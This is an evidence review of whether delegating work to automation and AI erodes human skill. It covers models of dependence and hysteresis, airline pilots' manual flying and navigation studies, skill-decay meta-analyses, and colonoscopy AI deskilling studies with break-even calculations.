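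Even with ε at 0.01, at the paper's baseline rates, full delegation takes about 154 time units to reduce an expert to a hundredth of full capability, and practice then restores the expert to half of full capability in about 78. If the loss took ten years, this recovery would take about five, so the equation does not support the paper's claim that a decade of delegation would take centuries of practice to undo. The supplement's estimate of about 2,000 time units for recovery to half capability does not account for learning speeding up as skill returns.

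The data cannot show which learning equation is right, because they include no cases of recovery after withdrawal. Park and colleagues based their forgetting rates on four studies, of school students, endoscopists, satnav users and airline pilots. They calculated each rate from a single figure for lost skill. As evidence of recovery, they cite students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers. They write that these students "recovered fully", but they also report that the students' skills had not declined.

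### The threshold of 0.85, compulsory practice and school tests

Park and colleagues also report a critical level of AI capability near 0.85, on a scale where 1 is full human capability. They simulated 100 people at 50 levels of AI capability, with 50 runs at each level. Average human capability stayed above 0.8 when AI capability was below 0.80, then fell to 0.59 at 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.90. The critical level is where this fall is steepest. The equations have no tipping point there, since full human capability without delegation remains stable until AI capability reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse to random fluctuations that push people across the dividing line into dependence.

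The starting point probably contributes as well. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is already better than most of them. Park and colleagues varied the speeds of learning and forgetting, social pressure, the range of tasks AI can do and people's readiness to adopt it, but not the starting capability. The critical level stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 in those tests. The paper divides AI systems' scores on exams and coding tests by human scores and places GPT-4, released in 2023, at 0.86. This ratio may not be the same quantity as AI capability in the simulation, which people compare with their own ability at work.

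With AI capability at 0.9, requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks unaided raised their average capability from 0.159 to 0.305. This is the "92% more capability" in the abstract, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full capability. The average passed one half only when people had to do 40 per cent of tasks unaided, which raised it to 0.528. Occasional AI failures also raised average capability, because they forced everyone to practise. It was 0.346 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, compared with 0.127 when the AI never failed.

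The most direct comparison with data uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues fitted their equation to 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using each country's internet adoption as its level of delegation. The equation has three parameters and accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in scores. Fitting a separate straight line to each country accounted for 98.1 per cent but needed 30 parameters.

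This fit doesn't test lock-in because internet adoption was an external input to the model. Falling skill could not lead the simulated pupils to delegate more, and without that response the capability equation has no second stable state. Internet access is also a loose proxy for delegating schoolwork, and the scores end before generative AI was widely used. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish causation from these data, and they write that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the predicted thresholds or bistability.

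### Dependence as contagion and as temptation

Solé, Ruffini and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus*, treat AI use as something people catch from one another. In their model, people move between three states: uncoupled, coupled and persistently dependent. Social transmission, recovery and collective reinforcement produce tipping points and lock-in. A disease spreads if each case infects more than one other person before recovering. Lambiotte applies the same count to holdouts, so that unaided work is what spreads. His model derives the chance of return from each person's relearning, whereas Solé and colleagues treat recovery as a transition between states. They suggest "cognitive immunization", which means slowing transmission and making dependence easier to reverse.

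In *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026), the trap arises from a single user's choices. As in Lambiotte's model, the user relearns readily, at a speed proportional to the missing skill. But once her competence drops below about half, she becomes much more tempted to hand work to the tool. With the parameters Krakauer chose, a trained user loses her competence when the tool is available more than 87 per cent of the time, and she regains it only if availability falls below 38 per cent. Someone who never learned the skill becomes dependent at about 38 per cent. Two people with the same calculator can therefore differ greatly in arithmetic skill, depending on whether they learned to calculate before they got it.

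In Krakauer's model, unlike the others, a user can rebuild only as much competence as the tool's workings reveal. A map shows how places connect, so its user can learn the layout of a town, while a satellite navigator does not show how the route was chosen. A sufficiently opaque tool leaves even an expert dependent in this model, because Krakauer assumes that all learning takes place through the tool. A driver who switches off the navigator and practises with a paper map would not face this limit.

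His population model includes a network effect, in which the tool fails less often as more people rely on it. Its failure rate falls from 60 per cent when nobody relies on it to zero when everybody does. He chose these figures to show how a population could become trapped, and they are not measurements of any real tool.

Krakauer compares his model with studies of skill decay, navigation, abacus training and aviation. These studies are good evidence that unused skills fade and that people delegate more when a tool is available. His evidence table grades the support for bistability as moderate and indirect, but its caption lists "only correlational support". The main evidence is a description of pilots who rarely fly by hand, lose confidence and then prefer the automation even more. This cycle could lead to two stable states, but skill could also settle at a single, somewhat lower level.

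### What calibration would require

The most important missing data for these models is how fast people relearn skills. Studies usually test people while they use a tool or shortly after they lose it, which reveals little about how fast skill comes back. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that irreversible decline caused by AI remains a hypothesis. One of the longer studies it describes followed 54 adults through three 20-minute essay sessions over four months, and only 18 returned for a session in which they switched conditions.

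A useful study would withdraw AI from people with different amounts of remaining skill and test them repeatedly as they practise. Those with almost no skill left should improve very slowly at first if Park and colleagues are right, but fastest if Lambiotte is right. The study would also need to record what help people had, because a good teacher could make the first pattern look like the second.

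Researchers would also have to observe how long people persist with unaided work before they reconsider. Krakauer's fit to older studies of skill decay gives unpractised cognitive skills a half-life of about 48 days. If relearning takes as long, and no skill floor, crowding or network gain applies, the formula ρ/(1 + ρ) puts the threshold of return at 0.17 when people reconsider weekly, 0.46 when monthly and 0.72 when every three months. The same skill could therefore be hard to recover in one workplace and fairly easy in another. To compare these thresholds with a real job, researchers would need to value AI-assisted work and practised unaided work on the same scale, including the harm from errors.

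Researchers have to measure unaided skill separately in people who use AI and people who don't, because averaging the two groups hides the difference that matters most in Lambiotte's simulations. Krakauer proposes varying the tool's availability instead of its benefit in the raise-and-lower test described earlier. Experimenters would have to hold availability at each level long enough for both skill and habits to settle, or they would mistake a slow response for a lasting one.

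## Airline pilots: which skills fade under automation and how they are kept

Airline pilots handed much of their work to machines decades ago, but they must still be able to take over within seconds if a machine fails. Researchers have tested how well pilots fly without automation, and regulators make them practise doing so, so their case shows which skills fade, how fast, and what it takes to keep them.

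### What the machines do and what pilots still practise

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes the systems that automate most of the pilots' work on a Boeing 747-400. The autopilot moves the controls and the autothrottle sets the engine power. A flight director calculates and displays the right control movements, so a pilot can still follow its cues with the autopilot off. The flight management computer stores the whole route, tracks the aircraft's position and sets up each new leg as the last one ends. An alerting system monitors for failures and recommends responses to many of them.

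Pilots have two ways to stay in practice. Many airlines let them occasionally switch off some of the automation. Standard procedures also require crews to check the computer's work, for example by making their own rough estimate of where the descent should begin or comparing a new course with the chart.

Casner and his team asked 16 working 747-400 pilots from US airlines what they practised. These pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, and all had learned to fly on basic instruments. Eleven at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two ever turned off both. None practised navigating by VOR, an older system of radio beacons, without the computer's route for reference. The pilots mostly chose to practise moving the controls and seldom practised working out where to go.

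### Hand-flying, navigation and fault-finding

Each pilot then spent about five hours at a NASA research centre, flying a 747-400 simulator into Memphis, an airport new to most of them. A second pilot, who worked for the experimenters, carried out routine tasks on request but did not give advice or point out errors.

To test hand-flying, the experimenters had the pilots follow a stored route with the autopilot on, by hand with the flight director's cues, and by hand from the basic instruments alone. They counted an error if a pilot strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude or 10 knots from the assigned speed. During the arrival, pilots missed 1 of 48 altitude targets with the autopilot on and 5 of 48 in each of the hand-flown versions. They left the assigned course once in 96 hand-flown attempts. They had more trouble with speed, missing 12 of 32 targets in one hand-flown version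 of the missed approach, in which a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-flying was a little rusty but largely intact, even in pilots who rarely practised it.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the computer. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune a beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart, and four did not set the final approach course. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Seven misjudged where to break off the landing, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot made none of these errors. Most of the others had lost track of where they were in the procedure and what came next.

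Losing the skill of VOR navigation matters even though airline pilots rarely need it, because a pilot who cannot keep track of the aircraft's position without help is less likely to notice when someone has entered the wrong route into the computer.

For the last test, the experimenters secretly disabled the failure warnings and introduced three faults. Almost every pilot noticed each time that something was wrong, but they didn't always respond correctly. When one altimeter lagged, 11 of the 16 pilots compared it with the working altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one far enough to leave their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, all but one pilot set off the stall warning. Fourteen lowered the nose, as they should, but only five added power. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

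The airspeed fault resembles the start of the Air France 447 accident in 2009, when ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded that the pilot at the controls raised the nose too far, that the aircraft stalled and that the crew never recognised the stall. All 228 people on board died. The BEA also found that neither co-pilot had received high-altitude training in flying by hand or dealing with unreliable airspeed, but it did not establish that automation had eroded a skill these pilots once had.

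### Is it really automation that weakens the skills?

Some of the weakness in navigation that the 16 pilots showed in the simulator may also have been there from the start. Casner and colleagues had no record of how well these pilots had navigated earlier in their careers, and no comparison group that flew without automation.

Casner's team had one clue that the way pilots use automation matters. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20 per cent of the time when the computer was navigating, compared with 5 per cent when they were navigating themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The team suggested that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they don't. The correlation fits this explanation,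 but it would also appear if distractible people simply make more mistakes.

A 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer isolated the effect of disuse. They trained people to fly on instruments, stopped all their flying for four months and then tested them again. The trainees kept their well-learned control of the aircraft, but their ability to recall procedures, do mental calculations and picture the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly. The pattern matches the one in the 747 simulator, although the trainees had stopped flying altogether, while airline pilots spend hundreds of hours a year watching automation fly.

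Volz tested whether using automation maintains a skill in her Iowa State University thesis, *Cognitive skill degradation*. She first interviewed six pilots about flight planning, which involves working out a flight's route, time and fuel. They expected calculation and estimation to be the skills most at risk. Estimation matters because a pilot who roughly knows the right answer can spot a wrong one on the screen.

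She then trained students with no flight-planning experience until they met a set standard. The experiment had five sessions, two weeks apart, and 46 of the 59 students completed them all. Everyone planned a flight by hand in the first and last sessions. In the three sessions between, one group continued by hand, another used automation, and a third alternated between the two. The automation group's performance fell the most, and its members reported the highest workload. The group that always worked by hand declined the least and reported the lowest workload.

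This design has the earlier measurement and the comparison group that the 747 study lacked. It shows that using a planning tool does not maintain planning skill as well as planning by hand does. Because no group stopped planning completely, the study can't show whether using the tool is worse than not planning. The students were also beginners with a few hours of practice, and experienced pilots may keep the same skills for longer.

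### How fast unused skills fade

Psychologists have combined hundreds of studies of skill decay, most from outside aviation. They usually express the loss as an effect size, the fall in the average score divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. A loss of 1 would drop an average performer to a level that 84 per cent of people had exceeded before the break from practice.

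Winfred Arthur (the psychologist, not the economist who wrote about lock-in), Bennett and colleagues analysed 189 results from 53 articles in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998). The average loss grew over time, but not steadily. It was close to zero on the day of training, 1.01 after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months, 1.03 after six months to a year, and 1.27 after more than a year. The last figure comes from only three results.

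Cognitive tasks had an average loss of 1.15, compared with 0.75 for physical tasks, which agrees with the flying studies. But some of this difference may come from how researchers measured performance. They scored 87 per cent of the cognitive results on accuracy, compared with 72 per cent of the physical ones, and the average loss was 1.00 on tasks scored on accuracy and 0.32 on tasks scored on speed.

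A much larger analysis by Tatel and Ackerman (2025), *Procedural skill retention and decay*, covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It includes only skills that involve movement, such as typing, surgery or driving, and not purely mental tasks. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. On tests that combined the two, this took 11 months.

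The analysis grew out of a dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), which gives the expected skill loss after different periods without regular use.

| What the test measured | Loss after 3 months | Loss after 6 months | Loss after 12 months | Loss after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.18 | 2.12 |
| Speed | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.66 |
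| A mixture of both | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 2.07 |

The figures for long breaks are less certain than those for short ones, because only 14 of the 493 intervals in the studies Tatel collected were longer than a year. The averages also don't show the large differences between tasks. Accuracy faded 0.11 standard deviations a month more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory exercises, which suggests that people at work may keep more of their skill than the table implies.

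These rates are slower than those in some models of delegation. Krakauer estimated a half-life of 48 days for cognitive skills, while the gain in accuracy on tasks that involve movement takes about four times as long to halve. Both could be right, since the tasks differ. A model of dependence that uses a single rate of forgetting will be wrong about some part of almost any job.

### Why relearning is faster than learning

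If the straight-line trend in Tatel's data continued, people would take one to two and a half years to lose everything they had gained in training. But people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, even though their first attempts after a long break fall short of their old standard. In an early study that Tatel describes, a psychologist called Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for a little more than two years, and then retrained over 11 days. Swift found the same pattern in two people he had trained to juggle, and other researchers found it in typing. One of them tested his own typing again after 25 years without practice, and once more after 50, when he was over 80.

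A test straight after a break measures what someone can do immediately, which can be much less than what remains in memory. According to one theory Tatel reviews, the memory of a movement weakens without use. According to another, the memory survives but skills learned later interfere with retrieving it. In either case, some practice could restore a skill that seemed lost. Recovery can be quick enough to distort research on forgetting, so Tatel and Ackerman warn that studies must separate what people retained from what they relearned during the test.

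The early studies had only one or two subjects each, often the researchers themselves, and their tasks were simpler than flying an airliner. They are good evidence that people retain part of a lapsed skill, but we can't reliably estimate from them how much time a pilot or an insurance assessor would save when relearning one.

Even so, they expose a weakness in the models. Lambiotte's equation and the one by Park and colleagues both describe skill with a single number, so a beginner and a lapsed expert with the same score improve at the same speed. If lapsed experts improve faster, a model based on how beginners learn makes going back look harder than it is, because whether a population can go back depends on how fast it relearns. Evidence that people who were once good at their work have become worse is therefore not enough to show that delegation is irreversible.

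Casner and colleagues warn that hand-flying skills last only if pilots first master them, and that their findings might not hold if airlines reduced this part of basic training. A pilot who trained mostly on automation would have no earlier skill to recover.

### Returning after months away

The Covid-19 groundings came closer to testing whether people can return to skilled work after a long break than any experiment researchers could have arranged, because large numbers of trained people stopped practising at about the same time and later went back. Concern about skill loss extended beyond pilots. In *The risk of Skill Degradation during the Covid-19 Crisis*, a paper dated 31 March 2020, Austro Control, which manages Austrian air traffic, was already looking for evidence on how time out of practice would affect its operational and technical staff.

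US airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in their type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A pilot who misses this limit must make three more under an examiner's supervision, in the aircraft or an approved simulator. These must include a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and a landing on instruments in the lowest visibility the airline may accept. They fit into a single simulator session, although pilots whose regular training had also lapsed needed more. This legal minimum does not measure how long full recovery takes. Incident counts from those years are also a poor measure of lost skill, because returning pilots flew fewer flights in lighter traffic.

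*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a simulator study funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives more direct evidence about absences of this length. It compared eight pilots who met the recency rule with eight who had not flown for 6 to 12 months and eight who had not flown for 12 to 24 months. Half the pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator and half a Boeing 737 simulator, through seven scenarios on a flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles.

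The most vulnerable knowledge was about the automation itself, such as how the flight management system, autopilot and autothrottle work together. Collecting information, combining it and making estimates seemed to suffer more than planning, prediction or communication. Pilots who had been away for more than a year did the vulnerable tasks slightly less often. But Lubold and colleagues concluded that time away did not explain all the differences they saw, and groups of eight are too small to reliably separate the effect of time away from differences between individuals.

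The pandemic is also an imperfect comparison with delegation, because pilots who stopped flying lost practice with the automation as well as with manual flying. A pilot returning in 2021 had to relearn how to manage the automation. Someone who gives up AI doesn't need to relearn how to use it, but may have gone far longer than two years without working unaided.

### Do the countermeasures work?

Regulators use both binding rules and advice. In addition to the 90-day limit, which has a close European equivalent, airline pilots in the US and Europe must regularly return to the simulator for training and checks. Since 2019, US airlines have also had to give pilots simulator training in flying by hand with unreliable airspeed and in recovering from a full stall, which the crew of Air France 447 failed to do. In 2013, the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, each urged airlines to encourage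 hand-flying when conditions were suitable. The FAA's broader 2022 guidance on managing the flight path treats hand-flying, use of automation and monitoring as connected skills. Airlines can decide how much of this advice to follow.

There is good evidence that practice helps people keep skills in general, but little evidence for airline pilots. In Tatel's data, occasional chances to use a skill slowed the loss of accuracy by 0.06 standard deviations a month but had no clear effect on speed. In Volz's experiment, the students who worked by hand throughout kept the most skill.

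But practice has to match the skill. Seven of the 16 pilots in the 747 study said their regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings. These seven did no better than the others on any of the three faults. Sixteen pilots are too few to rule out a benefit, but Casner and colleagues plausibly suggest that airlines may rehearse the same few failures, so pilots learn to recognise those and get little practice in diagnosing unfamiliar ones.

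They similarly concluded that the most popular way to practice hand-flying, following the flight director's cues with the autopilot off, probably does not keep pilots sharp at reading the basic instruments. They recommended some flying with both the autopilot and the flight director off, more frequent practice in navigation and fault-finding, and closer monitoring of the automation. They were unsure about closer monitoring, since people find it hard to keep their attention on a system that rarely fails.

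The takeoff and landing rule has a related weakness. Takeoffs and landings are the part of the job that relies most on hand-eye skill, which lasts best, and a pilot can satisfy the rule without ever navigating unaided. The limits for US pilots in general match the research more closely. Casner and colleagues explain that a pilot may still fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months. Instrument flying demands more memory and attention.

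### What other delegated work lacks

Regulators can make pilots practise because pilots need a current licence to work, simulators let them rehearse rare failures safely, and the same rules apply to every airline. Since every airline must pay for simulator time, none loses business to a rival that saves money by skipping it. The rules also limit how far skill can fall before somebody notices, because a pilot who performs badly in a check has to retrain even if the automation has worked perfectly all year.

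The insurance office has none of this. Its assessors can approve an AI system's drafts for ten years without anyone asking them to decide a claim alone. If the manager sets aside an afternoon a week for unaided work, she bears the whole cost, while a competitor that skips it can charge less. Licensing assessors would protect their skill only if they had to work unaided to renew the licence.

The office could at least build its own version of a simulator at little cost. It has years of old claims, including some where a court or an appeal later settled the right answer, and assessors could decide a few each month before seeing a draft. The pilots' results suggest choosing awkward claims, because assessors who practise only on routine ones may stay good at routine work but fail to notice when something is wrong, like a pilot who can still hold an altitude but misses a faulty altimeter.

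## Colonoscopy: detection without AI after months of working with it

Unlike the 747 study, research on colonoscopy had a record of how well people worked before they had automation. Hospitals routinely count what each doctor finds, so researchers could compare the same doctors' unaided results before and after AI arrived.

### What endoscopists look for and what the AI marks

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling it back. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, noncancerous growths that can become cancer and that can usually be removed during the examination. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop or die of bowel cancer later, so hospitals treat the rate as a measure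 of quality.

The AI analyses the video as it comes in. It usually draws a green box around anything suspicious (Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues, 2026, *Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy*), and the doctor decides whether the box contains a real growth. The AI can only mark what the camera shows, so no box appears in a fold of the bowel that the doctor skips.

### The fall in unaided detection at four Polish centres

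Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool between 25 November and 14 December 2021. In a trial at these centres, the tool came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these unassisted colonoscopies with those done in the three months or so before the centres introduced the tool. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to allow time for the doctors to get used to the tool.

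Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been practising for 27.6 years on average. Before the AI tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 patients examined without AI, or 22.4 per cent. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so the data are compatible with a small decline or a very large one. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the reason for the examination and differences between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower, with an interval from 11 to 47 per cent.

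Other measures changed less. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance. The average for advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, was almost the same before (0.062) and after (0.063). The doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. Advanced adenomas and cancers are too rare for a study of this size to detect a modest change.

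The decline was also uneven. At the two centres with the highest initial rates, detection fell from 39.7 to 27.6 per cent and from 29.4 to 21.0 per cent. At the other two, it fell from 22.9 to 19.0 per cent and from 21.7 to 20.9 per cent. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, which accounts for about two thirds of the overall fall, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that centres with high detection had more room to decline. They acknowledge that regression to the mean could also explain the pattern, since an unusually high rate is often partly luck and tends to be lower when measured again.

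### Did AI cause the fall?

After the tool arrived, the date of the examination determined whether a patient's doctor had AI, so doctors could not save it for difficult cases. The comparison between the periods before and after its arrival has no similar safeguard. The study also had no group of centres without AI to show whether detection would have changed anyway.

The number of colonoscopies in the study also rose between the periods, from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time. Data from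 a Montreal hospital give this idea little support. According to the conference abstract *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, unaided detection there was as high in a doctor's fourth to seventh colonoscopy of the day as in the first three. But fatigue within a day may differ from fatigue over months of heavier work, and the Polish study has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

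The patients also differed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas far more often in patients over 60. The share of men rose from 38.0 to 45.4 per cent, which should have increased detection, because men had adenomas more often. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. People who came off a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that these adjustments missed.

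The results from the days with AI add to the doubt. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 48 randomised trials, found that the tool used in Poland raised the detection rate by 26 per cent relative to unaided colonoscopy. The Polish doctors' unaided rate was 28.4 per cent before the tool arrived, so if nothing else had changed, their rate with AI should have been about 36 per cent. It was 25.3 per cent. So whatever reduced detection on days without AI probably reduced it on days with AI too. Reliance on the tool could have this effect if it led doctors to inspect the bowel less thoroughly, because AI cannot mark what they never bring into view. Different patients or a rushed schedule could also explain it.

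The study is therefore good evidence that unaided detection fell at these centres, but weaker evidence that AI caused the drop. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work periods with and without AI in random order.

### Lost skill or lower vigilance

Even if AI caused the whole fall in detection, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may still have been able to recognise an adenoma, but have searched less attentively because they had grown used to AI's help.

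Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. His doubt is supported by how often the doctors still practised without AI in the second period, when 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies, almost half, were unaided. Tatel and Ackerman estimate that accuracy in a physical skill takes more than six months to fall halfway back even without practice. Spotting adenomas depends more on perception than on movement, though, and may fade faster.

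Budzyń and colleagues also cite some direct evidence of changes in attention. In one experiment, endoscopists' eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was running. In another, on mammograms, doctors detected less when they expected AI support.

Lower vigilance and lost skill should affect detection differently once the tool is permanently removed. Vigilance should return within days, once doctors know that the AI will no longer mark polyps for them, and a reminder or a published ranking of detection rates might restore it sooner. If doctors had lost skill, detection would stay low however hard they tried and would improve gradually with practice. Researchers could also distinguish the two without removing the tool, by formally testing doctors on finding adenomas in recorded videos. Doctors who were only inattentive at work would do as well as ever, because they would know they were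 being tested. A changed way of looking, such as resting the eyes on the middle of the screen, would be harder to classify, since it might persist out of habit in a doctor whose skill was intact.

The difference matters to a hospital that wants to know whether it can manage without AI. If it tests this by switching the tool off every other day, as the Polish centres in effect did, it may see poor results that would disappear if it switched the tool off permanently.

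### The letters and the reply

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted the findings more favourably. They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as exposing parts of the bowel that are hard to see. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when AI is missing or wrong. The Polish results do not show such a benefit, since the doctors found no more advanced adenomas than before and detected no more with AI than they once had without it, although nobody measured how much of the bowel they exposed.

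Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter, were more worried. The Polish study's detection rate did not include sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also lead to cancer and look quite different from ordinary adenomas. They feared that doctors who wait for the AI's cues would miss growths the AI overlooks, and that trainees might never learn to search properly. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that the loss could be larger for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort, but that this needed testing. When a third correspondent raised the effect on less experienced doctors, they answered that evidence was scarce. They described their study as a source of hypotheses, not firm conclusions.

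Both letters sensibly recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, but the Polish doctors were already doing far more unaided work than any hospital is likely to schedule as practice. If AI did cause their decline, unaided work alone was not enough to prevent it. Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend recording each doctor's results with and without AI separately. This would at least reveal a decline, which a combined figure can hide for as long as the tool keeps working.

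### What happened when doctors gave up the tool

The Polish centres switched their AI off only on certain days and never withdrew it, although the authors' reply refers to a reduction in detection "once AI was withdrawn". The study also ended after about three months. It can therefore show that unaided performance declined while doctors were using the tool, but not whether it would have recovered if they had stopped, which is what hysteresis depends on.

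If the whole fall were a lasting loss of skill, the threshold for adopting AI would be six percentage points higher than the threshold for giving it up. Doctors who wanted to find as many adenomas as possible would adopt AI once their detection rate with it exceeded 28.4 per cent, but would not give it up until that rate fell below 22.4 per cent. If the fall came from inattention on days without AI, this gap would close soon after doctors stopped using AI entirely.

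*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing this. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, counting any growth of that size whether or not it was an adenoma. This is quicker to record than the adenoma detection rate because no laboratory has to examine the tissue.

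| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after they stopped using the AI than before they started. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. When the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the apparent improvement almost disappeared.

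Pedersen and colleagues, including Mori, who worked on both studies, suggest that the loss seen in Poland may disappear once the tool is removed. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not measure unaided detection during the phase with AI, so they cannot show there was a loss to recover from. The experienced doctors found no more with AI than without it and may never have come to rely on it. For them, the results are also compatible with anything from a fall in detection of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a substantial lasting loss is still possible. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden some harm.

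*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for longer, at a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. It tracked detection with and without the tool from 2021 to 2023. As in Poland, doctors alternated between the two. Their unaided detection did not decline. Those who started with a detection rate of at least 25 per cent continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that alternating always damages unaided work, though three years of ordinary learning could have outweighed a loss caused by AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) also points out that the team included developers of the AI system.

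Trainees may be affected differently, because they have no earlier skill to rely on. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that Polish doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. The study compared only six doctors, so the result could easily be due to individual differences between them.

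There is even less evidence from other specialties. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study, and no comparable before-and-after result from radiology or pathology.

### How often AI would have to be missing

Whether AI is still worthwhile after such a loss depends on how often it is unavailable. Suppose a clinic performs 1,000 colonoscopies a year and its doctors originally detect adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients, or 284 people. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. With that increase, the clinic would find adenomas in 365 people if the AI were always available. If the doctors' unaided rate sinks to 22.4 per cent, as in Poland, and the AI is unavailable for a tenth of the colonoscopies, the clinic finds adenomas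 in about 351 people (900 × 0.365 + 100 × 0.224), still far more than the original 284.

The clinic breaks even when the patients it gains with AI equal those it loses without it. If G is the gain with AI, L is the loss without it and f is the fraction of colonoscopies for which AI is unavailable, this happens when (1 − f)G = fL, or

f = G/(G + L) = 8.1/(8.1 + 6.0) = 0.57

The AI would have to be unavailable for 57 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinic did worse than if it had never adopted it.

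This figure depends heavily on the gain from AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that trials exaggerate that gain, because doctors in the comparison groups may also have been using AI on other days and become worse without it. If they had lost the full 6.0 points, the true gain over their original performance would be only 2.1 points, and the clinic would break even if AI were unavailable for 26 per cent of colonoscopies.

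A trial in the health system for US military veterans avoids this problem, because its comparison sites had not received the devices. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, report that detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at 42 randomly chosen facilities that received AI, and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at 97 that did not. The difference between these changes is 4.9 points, so the break-even point is 45 per cent. AI therefore seems to help doctors find more than they did before they had it, though the gain is smaller than in the earlier trials. The trial did not determine whether the doctors became worse at detection without AI.

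Some doctors may gain almost nothing from AI. The experienced endoscopists in Norway detected no more with it, and neither did the highly experienced ones in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomised trial. If such doctors lost any unaided skill, they would do worse overall if they ever had to work without the tool.

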